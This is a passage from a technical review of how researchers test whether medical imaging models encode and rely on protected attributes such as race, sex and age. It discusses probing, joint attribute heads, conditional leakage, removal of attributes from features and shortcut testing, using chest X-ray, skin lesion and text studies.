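The two heads might use the same features but produce unrelated outputs. For example, disease could depend on x₁ + x₂ and sex on x₁ − x₂, so both heads need both features. If each feature follows a bell curve of the same width, knowing the sum doesn't help predict the difference, so sex is irrelevant to the disease prediction. A probe can still predict sex from Z if Z contains both features.

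Finally, both tasks might depend on x₁ + x₂, so they share features and outputs. Anyone who can predict the disease can then predict sex. Real tasks can overlap to any degree between these extremes.

A failed probe suggests that the tasks share nothing. If the probe succeeds, the tasks may share only features, or they may share outputs as well, and Glocker and colleagues show that even perfect accuracy cannot distinguish these two cases. They consider a model potentially safe if the tasks share only features, but would avoid it if the tasks share outputs and the attribute should play no part in the diagnosis.

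The probe's result also depends on what the encoder stores. If the encoder stored only the sum x₁ + x₂, a sex probe would fail even though both tasks use the same image features.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients in CheXpert and 183,207 from 43,209 patients in MIMIC-CXR. They put all of a patient's images in the same set, whether training, validation or test. White patients accounted for 78% of the images in CheXpert and 77% in MIMIC-CXR, and Black patients for 7% and 19%. They used a DenseNet-121 and focused their analysis on two of its fourteen outputs, "pleural effusion" and "no finding".

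They first compared error rates between groups at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of all patients without the label. On CheXpert, the disease network detected effusions in 71% of the Black patients who had them, compared with 77% of White patients and 78% of Asian patients. To see whether the make-up of the test set explained the differences, they resampled it to balance race, age and disease prevalence. The differences for "no finding" disappeared on CheXpert and shrank on MIMIC-CXR. The difference for effusions remained, at 72% for Black patients compared with 78% for White patients and 80% for Asian patients.

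They then asked whether the network might be using race. They froze four encoders and trained a new output layer on each to predict it. The AUROCs on CheXpert, each for one group against the other two, were:

| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
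| Random weights, untrained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The encoder trained only on White patients could not have learned any association between race and disease, yet the probe predicted race as well from it as from the main network. The probe did equally well with the ImageNet encoder, which had not been trained on X-rays. Results for sex were similar, with AUROCs above 0.90 for the ImageNet encoder and for encoders trained on disease in all patients or only in men. Probe accuracy at this level is therefore not evidence that disease training taught a network to recognise race or sex.

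Next, they trained one network on disease, sex and race together. Its disease AUROC was practically the same as that of the network trained only on disease:

| Label | Dataset | Disease only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | CheXpert | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| No finding | MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pleural effusion | CheXpert | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Pleural effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The joint network also predicted sex and race about as well as networks trained for those tasks alone. Training it explicitly on sex and race did not help it detect disease, which Glocker and colleagues take as a hint that these attributes are not informative for detecting disease in these data.

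They address the objection that the disease network may have already learned to recognise sex and race. Attribute heads would then add nothing, and its disease AUROC would stay the same even if it relied on both. They reply that, in that case, probes on the disease network should predict sex and race about as well as the joint network does, but the joint network's AUROC was higher by an average of about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex.

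The reply shows that the disease network's features contain far less information about race than they could, but it doesn't rule out that the disease head uses the information they do contain. This weak signal might already help disease prediction as much as a stronger one would.

The error rates offer some evidence in the other direction. These are the shares of effusions that each network found:

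| Dataset | Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Disease only | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| CheXpert | Joint | 77% | 78% | 69% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Disease only | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Joint | 86% | 81% | 74% |

On MIMIC-CXR, the gap between White and Black patients grew from 5 to 12 percentage points, although the AUROC didn't change in either group. False positives among Black patients also fell, from 15% to 11%, so the joint network gave Black patients lower scores whether or not they had an effusion. Effusions are less common among Black patients in MIMIC-CXR (16% of images, compared with 27% for White patients), so scores would shift in this direction if the disease head had begun to use race. The confidence intervals for Black patients do not overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test patients. Retraining the same network from a different random start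 might also shift the scores.

AUROC alone would not have shown the change, and it can miss differences between groups in other models too. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* compared 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in AUROC within either of two hospitals. But false positive rates at a shared threshold differed between racial groups by a median of about 0.09, even with a randomly initialised encoder.

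### Where sex, disease and race fell in the features

In the last part of the experiment, Glocker and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the features of 1,000 test patients from each racial group, as they later did with the foundation model. In the disease network, the first component separated patients by disease, and plots showed no obvious pattern for sex or race. Younger patients clustered with "no finding", as expected. In the joint network, the first component mainly separated men from women, the second separated patients by disease, and the third and fourth mostly tracked race. Because principal components are perpendicular, Glocker and colleagues concluded that the tasks probably share features but have largely unrelated outputs.

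To support the plots, they tested statistically whether each component, and each of the two disease outputs, was distributed differently across groups. The table shows which differences were significant after correction for multiple testing. For race, it shows how many of the three pairs of groups differed significantly.

| | Disease-only: disease | Disease-only: race | Disease-only: sex | Joint: disease | Joint: race | Joint: sex |
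|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | Yes | 1 | No | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Component 2 | Yes | 2 | No | Yes | 0 | No |
| Component 3 | Yes | 1 | No | No | 3 | Yes |
| Component 4 | No | 0 | No | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| "No finding" output | Yes | 2 | No | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| "Effusion" output | Yes | 2 | No | Yes | 2 | Yes |

The joint network's second component fits the conclusion well, since it varied with disease but not detectably with race or sex. The other results in the table fit less well. The first component differed by disease, sex and race, so the labels did not separate neatly into different directions. The disease head also uses all 1,024 features, not just the second component, and its outputs differed significantly between men and women only after joint training.

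Principal component analysis produces perpendicular components from any data, so the fact that they are perpendicular is weak evidence. How closely each label lines up with a single component matters more.

Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease models use race. They warn, however, that visual inspection can miss weak correlations and that their tests suggest some association between protected characteristics and the disease predictions. They add that significance tests alone cannot establish unequal performance. If doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group, the labels would be wrong in a way that resampling cannot correct.

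The design also has two limits that better statistics would not remove. First, testing whether a network uses attribute information requires altering that information in a patient's features, which the researchers never did. Second, the joint network is different from the disease-only network in question. Its components show how an encoder can arrange sex, race and disease when trained on all three, but an encoder trained only on disease might arrange them differently.

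### When an attribute head helps the target

Adding an attribute head might still improve target prediction, as Caruana's argument about extra tasks suggests. The evidence is mixed, and the clearest gain is on text data.

Benton, Mitchell and Hovy (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health using Social Media Text*, predicted mental health conditions and suicide attempts from the tweets of 9,611 people. Gender was an extra task, with labels for 1,101 of them. They compared networks of similar size and reported these AUROCs:

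| Extra tasks | Anxiety | Bipolar disorder | Depression | Suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.552 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Other conditions | 0.786 | 0.743 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Other conditions and gender | 0.813 | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.835 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the other conditions, especially for bipolar disorder, which had only 234 cases. Adding gender raised the AUROC by 0.027 for anxiety and 0.009 for bipolar disorder, and made almost no difference to the other two conditions. Benton and colleagues write that gender's contribution was not statistically significant for most tasks. But the joint model predicted gender itself less accurately. Benton and colleagues suggest that the signs of one condition resemble those of another much more than they resemble the signs of being male.

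Attribute heads have so far done little for overall accuracy on medical images. Glocker and colleagues found no gain, and Brown and colleagues report that strengthening the encoding of age made no noticeable difference to effusion detection. One plausible reason is that sex and age are already easy to read from an X-ray. In Caruana's example, the extra task helped because it taught the network a feature it struggled to learn from the main task alone.

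In the most recent test, *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, with and without a second head that predicted sex or age. The loss for that head counted as much as the loss for the diagnosis. They also tested an adversarial version. For sex, they built seven training sets ranging from all male to all female, trained on each with five random seeds, and tested on equal numbers of men and women. The overall AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85 for every type of network, and none was clearly better.

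Raumanns and colleagues report that the sex head partly reduced differences in performance between men and women, but their results give this little support. When men made up 75% or more of the training set, both the ordinary network and the one with a sex head did better on men. When the set was balanced or had 75% or 95% women, both networks did equally well on men and women, so there was no gap to reduce. The networks differed only after training on women alone, when the ordinary network did better on women and the joint one didn't. But every sex label in that training set was the same, so the head couldn't learn to distinguish the sexes. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the difference may be due to chance.

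Their explanation is also doubtful. They suggest a sex head that learns its task well pushes the encoder towards features that do not vary with sex. But a positive gradient scale pushes the encoder towards features that separate men from women.

Their measurements of the sex head are more useful because they show how easily such a head can fail. Its AUROC was 0.73 after balanced training, but only 0.64 when 95% of the training patients were men and 0.61 when 95% were women. With either imbalance, the head confidently assigned nearly everyone to the majority sex. Strengthening or suppressing an attribute through a head like this requires enough examples of each group for the head to learn from.

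*Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification* (Oneto, Elders and colleagues, 2018) uses multi-task learning in a different sense. It treats predicting the outcome for each group as a separate task, for example, one for men and another for women. Each group s has its own linear model with weights w₀ + v_s, where w₀ is shared by all groups and training keeps the group's adjustment v_s small. A small group can then have its own model that also learns from the other groups' data. A constraint during training reduces differences in error rates between groups.

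Choosing a model by a person's recorded gender may be unlawful, so Oneto and colleagues first predict gender from the other data and use the prediction to choose the model. Two people with the same other data then get the same result, whatever their gender. They report the results below on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy is the average over men and women, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over high earners and everyone else.

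| Model, with fairness constraint | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, gender not an input | 82.0% | 0.06 |
| Group models chosen by true gender | 88.3% | 0.03 |
| Group models chosen by predicted gender | 87.6% | 0.01 |

Predicting gender kept nearly all the accuracy and narrowed the gap further. Oneto and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to errors in the gender prediction, which was right about 87% of the time overall but only 75% of the time for people close to the income model's decision boundary. For those people, the choice between the two models is partly random, which makes the treatment of men and women more equal.

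The figures need replication before anyone relies on them. Without the fairness constraint, a model trained only on men was right for 78.8% of men, while a single model trained on everyone was right for 85.4% of them. More than 20,000 men should be ample for a linear model, so training on them alone should not lower accuracy so much. The multi-task model for men has the same linear form, yet it reached 92.8%. For race, the accuracies on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, also agree to within half a percentage point in every setting, which would be a remarkable coincidence for such different prediction problems.

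## Measuring how much of the attribute can be recovered

A probe measures how much of the attribute can be recovered from a trained encoder's features, without changing the encoder as joint training does. The result depends on the encoder, the probe, the patients and the standard of comparison, so the same features can appear to contain little information about the attribute in one audit and a lot in another.

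### The probing procedure

1. Freeze the encoder and compute Z for every image.
2. Divide the people, not the images, into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train a new predictor of A on the training set's features, using the validation set to choose its settings.
4. Measure its performance on the test set.
5. Repeat with different random seeds and report the spread.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. Linear probes on six frozen encoders predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.94 and distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across encoders.

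The second step matters because those patients had nearly four X-rays each. If one patient's images fall on both sides of the split, a flexible probe can recognise the patient and predict the sex it learned from another image. One way to check for this is to assign each patient a random attribute by coin toss. No probe can predict this attribute for patients it hasn't seen, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 means that some patients have images on both sides of the split.

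The random seed used in training matters when the differences between networks are small. Brown and colleagues trained five copies of each disease network and probed them all for age. The average error was 11.9 years for networks trained on effusions and 11.3 years for networks trained on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The standard deviations between copies were 0.5 and 0.3 years, so comparing only one copy of each could easily have given the opposite ranking.

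*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied the procedure to networks for chest X-rays, eye disease and skin images, and found substantial information about age, race and sex across tasks and types of image.

### Reference points

A probe's score should be compared with two reference points, a constant guess and a network trained directly on A. In Brown and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, the constant guess was wrong about age by 13.6 years and the trained network by 6.4. Probes on the effusion networks' features closed about 24% of that gap. In the same team's skin-disease model, the probe's error was 9.6 years, between reference points of 13.3 and 7.3, so it closed 62% of the gap.

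The direct model isn't a true maximum, since a better network or more data might predict age more accurately.

Probing an untrained encoder shows how much of the score does not come from training. In the race probes that Glocker and colleagues ran on CheXpert, an encoder with random weights achieved more than two-thirds of the disease network's average advantage over guessing. Random layers scramble an image without erasing its information, and Glocker and colleagues compare a probe on such features to a simple logistic regression. The untrained baseline helps in judging what the encoder learned from disease training, but it is not evidence of privacy, because anyone who obtains the features can recover the attribute wherever the information came from.

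Doctors' performance can provide another reference point. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear probe on a frozen foundation model with three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience. The radiologists judged sex, age and race from 480 X-rays, with equal numbers from every subgroup, and the probe outperformed them. But the probe had trained on labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task, so the comparison doesn't show how well doctors could do with training.

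### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can miss an attribute that another probe recovers perfectly. Suppose Z is a single number that is always 0 for people in group 0, and −1 or +1 equally often for people in group 1. Both groups average 0. If Z is the score, half of group 1 ranks above group 0 and half below, so the AUROC is 0.5. A linear probe can only multiply Z by a weight and add a constant, which leaves the AUROC at 0.5. But the absolute value of Z equals the group number for everyone, so it identifies the group every time. A neural network can compute this with two hidden units, as max(0, Z) + max(0, −Z).

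Although a linear probe fails in this example, a cut-off at Z = 0.5 would classify three-quarters of people correctly if the groups were equally large. Ordinary training won't find this cut-off, because cross-entropy is lowest when the weight on Z is 0 and everyone gets the same score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that when the groups have equal mean features, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. This property, called linear guardedness, doesn't remove differences in spread or shape between the groups.

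Real features can differ between groups in ways that a linear formula misses. Kim and colleagues subtracted from each embedding the part that a linear formula could predict from the attribute. A small neural network still predicted sex from the remainder with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with an AUROC of 0.91.

The right probe depends on the question. Disease heads are usually linear, so a linear probe shows what such a head could pick up directly. If a hospital plans to share the features, the audit should also include nonlinear probes, because the recipient can train any model on them. However, a powerful probe may score highly even when the attribute is hard to extract from the features, so a high score alone doesn't show how difficult the extraction was.

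### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring that effort in bits. For example, a sender and a receiver might both have every patient's features, while only the sender knows each patient's sex and must transmit it in as short a message as possible. If both use a probe that gives probability p to a patient's true sex, transmitting it takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a coin-toss prediction and 0.15 bits for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence.

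The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so in the "online" version the two build one as they go. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of groups, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block's true labels. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time.

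Suppose 1,000 patients are split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500, and encoding the sex of the patients in the first block takes 100 bits. With one encoder, the probe then uses 0.2 bits per patient for the other two blocks, for a total of 280 bits. With another encoder, it uses 0.9 bits per patient in the second block and 0.2 in the third, for a total of 560. Both probes end up equally good, but sex is much easier to learn from the first encoder's representations.

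A second version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. Weights that need little precision are cheap to send, so training favours a simple probe. Its length is

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p]

The first term is the code length of the weights, measured by how far their learned distribution β diverges from a distribution α agreed in advance. The second is the expected code length of the labels given those weights.

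Voita and Titov tested both versions on grammar, using features from the language model ELMo. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. A control probe predicted random tags, fixed for each distinct word, which it could learn only by memorising words. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones, which would suggest that the features encode the random tags better. The online code gave the sensible ranking, with 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking for eight of ten probe designs, while description length never did. On the next layer, the variational method pruned the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

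The method would be useful for sex in chest X-rays, where linear probes on several encoders already reach an AUROC close to 1, which makes the encoders hard to compare by that measure. The baseline depends on group sizes. If 10% of patients belong to one group, knowing that proportion is enough to send the labels at 0.47 bits each, so a code that averages half a bit saves nothing by using Z. On average, the saving over that baseline can't exceed the mutual information between Z and A, so it is a conservative estimate of how much Z reveals about A.

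### What Y already reveals, and what Z adds

Some of what a probe recovers may be available from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues call this part "imputation". They use "conditional leakage" for what Z reveals about the attribute among people with the same Y, and "imputation ceiling" for the best AUROC achievable from Y alone. For a yes/no diagnosis and two groups, the ceiling is 0.5 plus half the absolute difference between the groups' disease rates, as calculated earlier. In CheXpert, 41% of White patients' X-rays and 33% of Black patients' show an effusion, so the ceiling for distinguishing the two groups is 0.54, well below the race probes' AUROCs.

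A score above the ceiling proves conditional leakage. If Z revealed nothing about A beyond Y, then for the purpose of guessing A, Z would be no better than a noisy copy of Y, and no score computed from it could exceed what Y allows. A score below the ceiling proves nothing, as an invented case shows. Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have the disease, so the ceiling is 0.8, and an attack on Z achieves an overall AUROC of 0.75. It looks as if Z reveals less than the diagnosis does. But with 100 people in each group, the 10,000 pairs of one person from each might divide like this:

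| Pair | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both sick | 16% | 90% |
| Both healthy | 16% | 90% |
| Group 1 sick, group 0 healthy | 64% | 66% |
| Group 1 healthy, group 0 sick | 4% | 98% |
| All pairs | 100% | 75% |

The attack's score is higher for healthy people than for sick people in the same group, which causes errors in the largest category of pairs. Anyone who knows the diagnoses can compare sick people only with sick people and healthy people only with healthy people, and will be right 90% of the time. He and colleagues found this pattern for chest tubes in hospital X-rays.

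The conditional AUROC keeps only the comparisons within a diagnosis:

AUROC_cond = v₁ AUROC(among Y=1) + v₀ AUROC(among Y=0)

Each weight v is one diagnosis's share of the within-diagnosis pairs. In the example, both weights are one half and the conditional AUROC is 0.9. An attack that used only the diagnosis would have an overall AUROC of 0.8 and a conditional AUROC of 0.5.

A conditional AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove safety either. Suppose the disease and the attribute A are independent coin tosses, and Z is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Z alone gives no information about A, but Z and the diagnosis together determine it. A linear attack given both still fails because it must use Z in the same direction for everyone, while Z = 1 means A = 1 in healthy people and A = 0 in sick people. He et al. therefore recommend nonlinear attacks and a separate AUROC for each diagnosis, since an average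 can hide a diagnosis in which the attribute is easy to recover.

The distinction between overall and conditional AUROC matters most when A and Y are strongly related. He et al. compared the two for 85 pairs of labels in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, after erasing the linearly recoverable information about one label in each pair. The average difference was 0.003, but it was 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of pairs.

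### Dataset leakage and model leakage

The earlier paper *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) compared dataset leakage, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts gender from an image's true labels, with model leakage, the accuracy of one that predicts it from a model's outputs. It used COCO, whose labels list the objects in a picture, and imSitu, whose labels name the activity. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing was right half the time.

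Because a model's mistakes usually destroy information, Wang and colleagues made the comparison fair by randomly flipping true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. They define bias amplification as the remaining difference between how well gender can be recovered from the predictions and from the flipped labels. They also repeated the test after discarding images until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

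| Training data | True labels | Labels with random errors | Model outputs | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing nearly eliminated dataset leakage but left amplification unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely on unlabelled features of the images. If children appear in many cooking pictures, a model may associate children with cooking. Since children appear more often with women, the model will then predict cooking more often for women, even if the training set shows equal numbers of men and women cooking.

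However, one classifier received yes/no labels, while the other received the model's raw scores before they were converted into decisions. In imSitu, each image has a single activity label, but the model produces a score for every activity, and those scores can preserve much of the information in Z. The results show that the outputs reveal more about gender than the labels do, but the extra detail in the scores could explain part of the amplification.

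The choice of classifier made little difference. On COCO's model outputs, a single layer reached 68.8% and larger networks reached 70.5% to 71.0%. But Wang and colleagues treat every leakage figure as a lower bound, because a better classifier might exist. Dataset leakage is a counterpart of the imputation ceiling that uses accuracy instead of AUROC, and He and colleagues point out that it has the same limitation. Model leakage below dataset leakage doesn't show that the model reveals nothing extra.

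### ShortKit-ML

Since every test misses some cases, another approach is to run many tests and count how many detect the attribute. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software package with more than 20 tests and benchmarks 13 that need only features and labels, including probes, clustering, feature-by-feature statistical tests and comparisons of predictions between groups.

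On synthetic data with no attribute information, three of the tests raised a false alarm every time. The last column leaves them out.

| Data | Attribute | Tests that flagged it (of 13) | Without the three (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 7 encoders | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert, 7 encoders | Age, race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 4 encoders | Sex | 5–6 | 2–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 4 encoders | Age, race | 5 | 2–3 |
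| CelebA, 1 encoder | Gender-related labels | 10 | 7 |

(Two of the adjusted ranges for MIMIC-CXR go one higher than the published ones, because one encoder had triggered only two of the three unreliable tests.)

Cajas and colleagues conclude that agreement between tests is better evidence than any single test. Their synthetic data support this, since requiring at least seven of twelve tests to agree produced no false alarms. But no attribute in MIMIC-CXR reached seven, not even sex, which a probe recovered almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's features. The evidence for race in MIMIC-CXR is also weaker than the number of positive tests suggests. A fourth test, based on frequency, always raised false alarms on synthetic features with 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's features have 768. Without the frequency test, only clustering flags race for three of the four encoders.

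The count also combines metrics that measure different things. Demographic parity and equalized odds compare a model's predictions between groups, so a result on either is not direct evidence that Z encodes the attribute.

ShortKit-ML's probes flagged sex for most encoders and race for none. Cajas and colleagues infer from this that race is encoded in a weaker or nonlinear form. But Kim and colleagues' linear probes found plenty of racial information in X-rays from the same hospital. They used 182,084 images, while ShortKit-ML used about 1,273 and merged all non-White patients into one group. The small sample and a strict threshold could explain why ShortKit-ML's probes missed race, even if it is encoded linearly.

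Cajas and colleagues also repeated the tests among patients with the same diagnosis, a rough check for conditional leakage. Across five diagnoses in CheXpert, an average of 3.6 of the ten remaining tests flagged sex. Among the 259 CheXpert cases with no finding, only one of the 13 tests flagged sex, and it was one of the three unreliable ones. Cajas and colleagues suggest that this result reflects differences between institutions, but there may have been too few cases for the tests to detect sex.

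### Errors that make features look clean

A linear probe's score of exactly 0.5 is misleading when it is measured on the same data used to remove the attribute. Removal methods that equalise the group means guarantee that score on that data, so it is no evidence about new people. In He and colleagues' CelebA experiments, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the removal data for every pair of labels and every encoder. On new people, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

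Accuracy hides leakage when one group is small. Black patients account for 7% of CheXpert's images, so a probe that never predicts "Black" is right 93% of the time, and a probe that detects many of them may be barely more accurate. AUROC avoids this problem, but estimating it still requires enough people from each group, and a conditional audit requires enough from each group within each diagnosis. He and colleagues kept a pair of CelebA labels only if every test set had at least 100 images for each of the four combinations.

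An auditor can also probe the wrong features. In the hospital-summary model described earlier, race was harder to predict from the state just before the summary than from an average over the whole prompt. The audit should cover the exact features that the disease head will receive or the hospital will share.

Finally, an attribute head that falls to chance accuracy during gradient reversal shows only that this particular head can no longer predict the attribute from the encoder's output. A new probe, trained after the encoder is frozen, can often still recover it.

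## Testing whether the model uses the attribute it encodes

Researchers train a probe's weights separately from the disease head's, so the probe can detect an attribute that the disease head doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a main limitation of probing. To test whether the model uses an attribute, researchers therefore have to change the attribute information. For chest X-rays, Brown and colleagues trained encoders to hold more or less age information, and Kim and colleagues subtracted attributes from finished features.

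### Encoding without use

An encoder can retain information that cannot help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help the networks choose an answer. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one network's features with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. On the full dataset, starting from random embeddings cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

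Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model uses the information it encodes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects, replacing parts of their internal state to see whether the predicted count changed. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts representing the objects, but replacing those parts had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count.

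In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the features and measuring how much worse the model performs. They tested BERT, a language model, on predicting words from its features. After removing each property that a linear probe could read, they passed the altered features to BERT's original output layer. BERT's accuracy before removal was about 94%.

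| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Guessing | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell where phrases start, but BERT did no worse without that information. The last column is a control in which the same number of random directions were removed. Removing the detailed part of speech meant deleting 585 directions from the features, which would damage almost any prediction, so only the loss beyond that in the control counts as evidence of use. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task, although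 with six points only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

Removal can also destroy more than the intended property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists precise erasure among the method's assumptions. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the true part-of-speech labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the missing labels could account for most of the damage.

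### What counts as a shortcut

Using a protected attribute is not always a fault. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One example is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray, for instance from a metal token in the picture. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the detector made reasonably good predictions, but not on X-rays from new hospitals.

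Age is harder to classify as a shortcut than a metal token is, because age raises the risk of many diseases. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that an attribute's effect on a model is partly biological and partly a shortcut. They redefine shortcut learning as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable. Cajas and colleagues use "shortcut" more loosely, applying it to conditional leakage, which is a form of encoding.

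### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues' method, shortcut testing, uses the gradient scale to vary how strongly the encoder represents an attribute. For age and effusion it works as follows:

1. Train joint networks at 25 gradient scales with five random seeds each, as described earlier, making 125 networks.
2. Probe each frozen encoder for age. The average error measures how much age information it holds.
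3. Measure how unequally each network performs across ages.
4. Discard networks with an effusion AUROC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between age error and unequal performance across the rest.

If the networks rely on age as a shortcut, performance should become more equal as age information is removed, whereas removing it should make no systematic difference if the information is incidental.

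Since age is continuous, the third step needs a measure that doesn't depend on arbitrary age bands. Brown and colleagues fitted one logistic curve to the chance that the network flags a patient who has an effusion, as a function of age, and another for patients without one. If the slopes of the curves are b₁ and b₀, the separation score is

S = (|b₁| + |b₀|) / 2

A score of 0 means that neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate steadily rises or falls with age. A slope of S multiplies the odds of a flag by e^(SΔ) over an age difference of Δ years, so a score of 0.01 corresponds to a 10.5% change in the odds per decade, and 0.02 to a 22.1% change. Networks trained only to predict a chest X-ray finding scored between 0.01 and 0.02, which Brown and colleagues consider likely to be unacceptable in the absence of other considerations.

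These percentages are changes in odds, although the paper describes them as changes in performance, so they can sound more alarming than they are. If a network detects 80% of effusions at one age, the odds of detection are 4 to 1. Raising those odds by 10.5% gives 4.42 to 1, or a detection rate of 81.6%.

The team tested the method on three versions of the NIH chest X-ray dataset. They made the biased version by preferentially dropping older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one. They made the balanced version by dropping patients until those with and without an effusion had similar ages.

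| Data | How much older patients with effusions were | Correlation between age error and separation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | About 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

A larger age error means less age information, so the negative correlations mean that separation falls as the encoder loses information about age. This indicates a shortcut. The test found a weak shortcut in the original data, a much stronger one in the biased data, and none in the balanced data, which is the order one would expect if the test works.

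Brown and colleagues also trained networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert patients recorded as Black or White. They scored the encoding of race by the probe's AUROC and measured unfairness by equalized odds. The correlation between the two was 0.469. Because a higher AUROC means more encoding, a positive correlation indicates a shortcut here, rather than a negative one. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so reducing the shortcut didn't require giving up accuracy in this case.

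The amount of encoding alone would have been a poor guide to the separation score. Among networks whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average score was 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384 after training on biased data. These scores correspond to changes in odds of 1.6% and 47% per decade of age. The networks encoded age about equally well but their average scores differed 24-fold, whereas *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that encoding attributes leads to fairness gaps.

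### Acne: unequal performance without a detected shortcut

Acne seemed a likely place to find a shortcut in Brown and colleagues' skin-disease data. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Its separation scores were between 0.058 and 0.076. The paper describes this as a difference of up to 53% per decade, which is a fall in the odds. Expressed as a rise, like the 47% for the biased effusion data, the difference is 113%.

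The correlation between age error and separation was only −0.177 (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that the unequal performance appears to have another cause. Acne may look different in older patients, the data may contain too few of them, or their recorded diagnoses may be less reliable.

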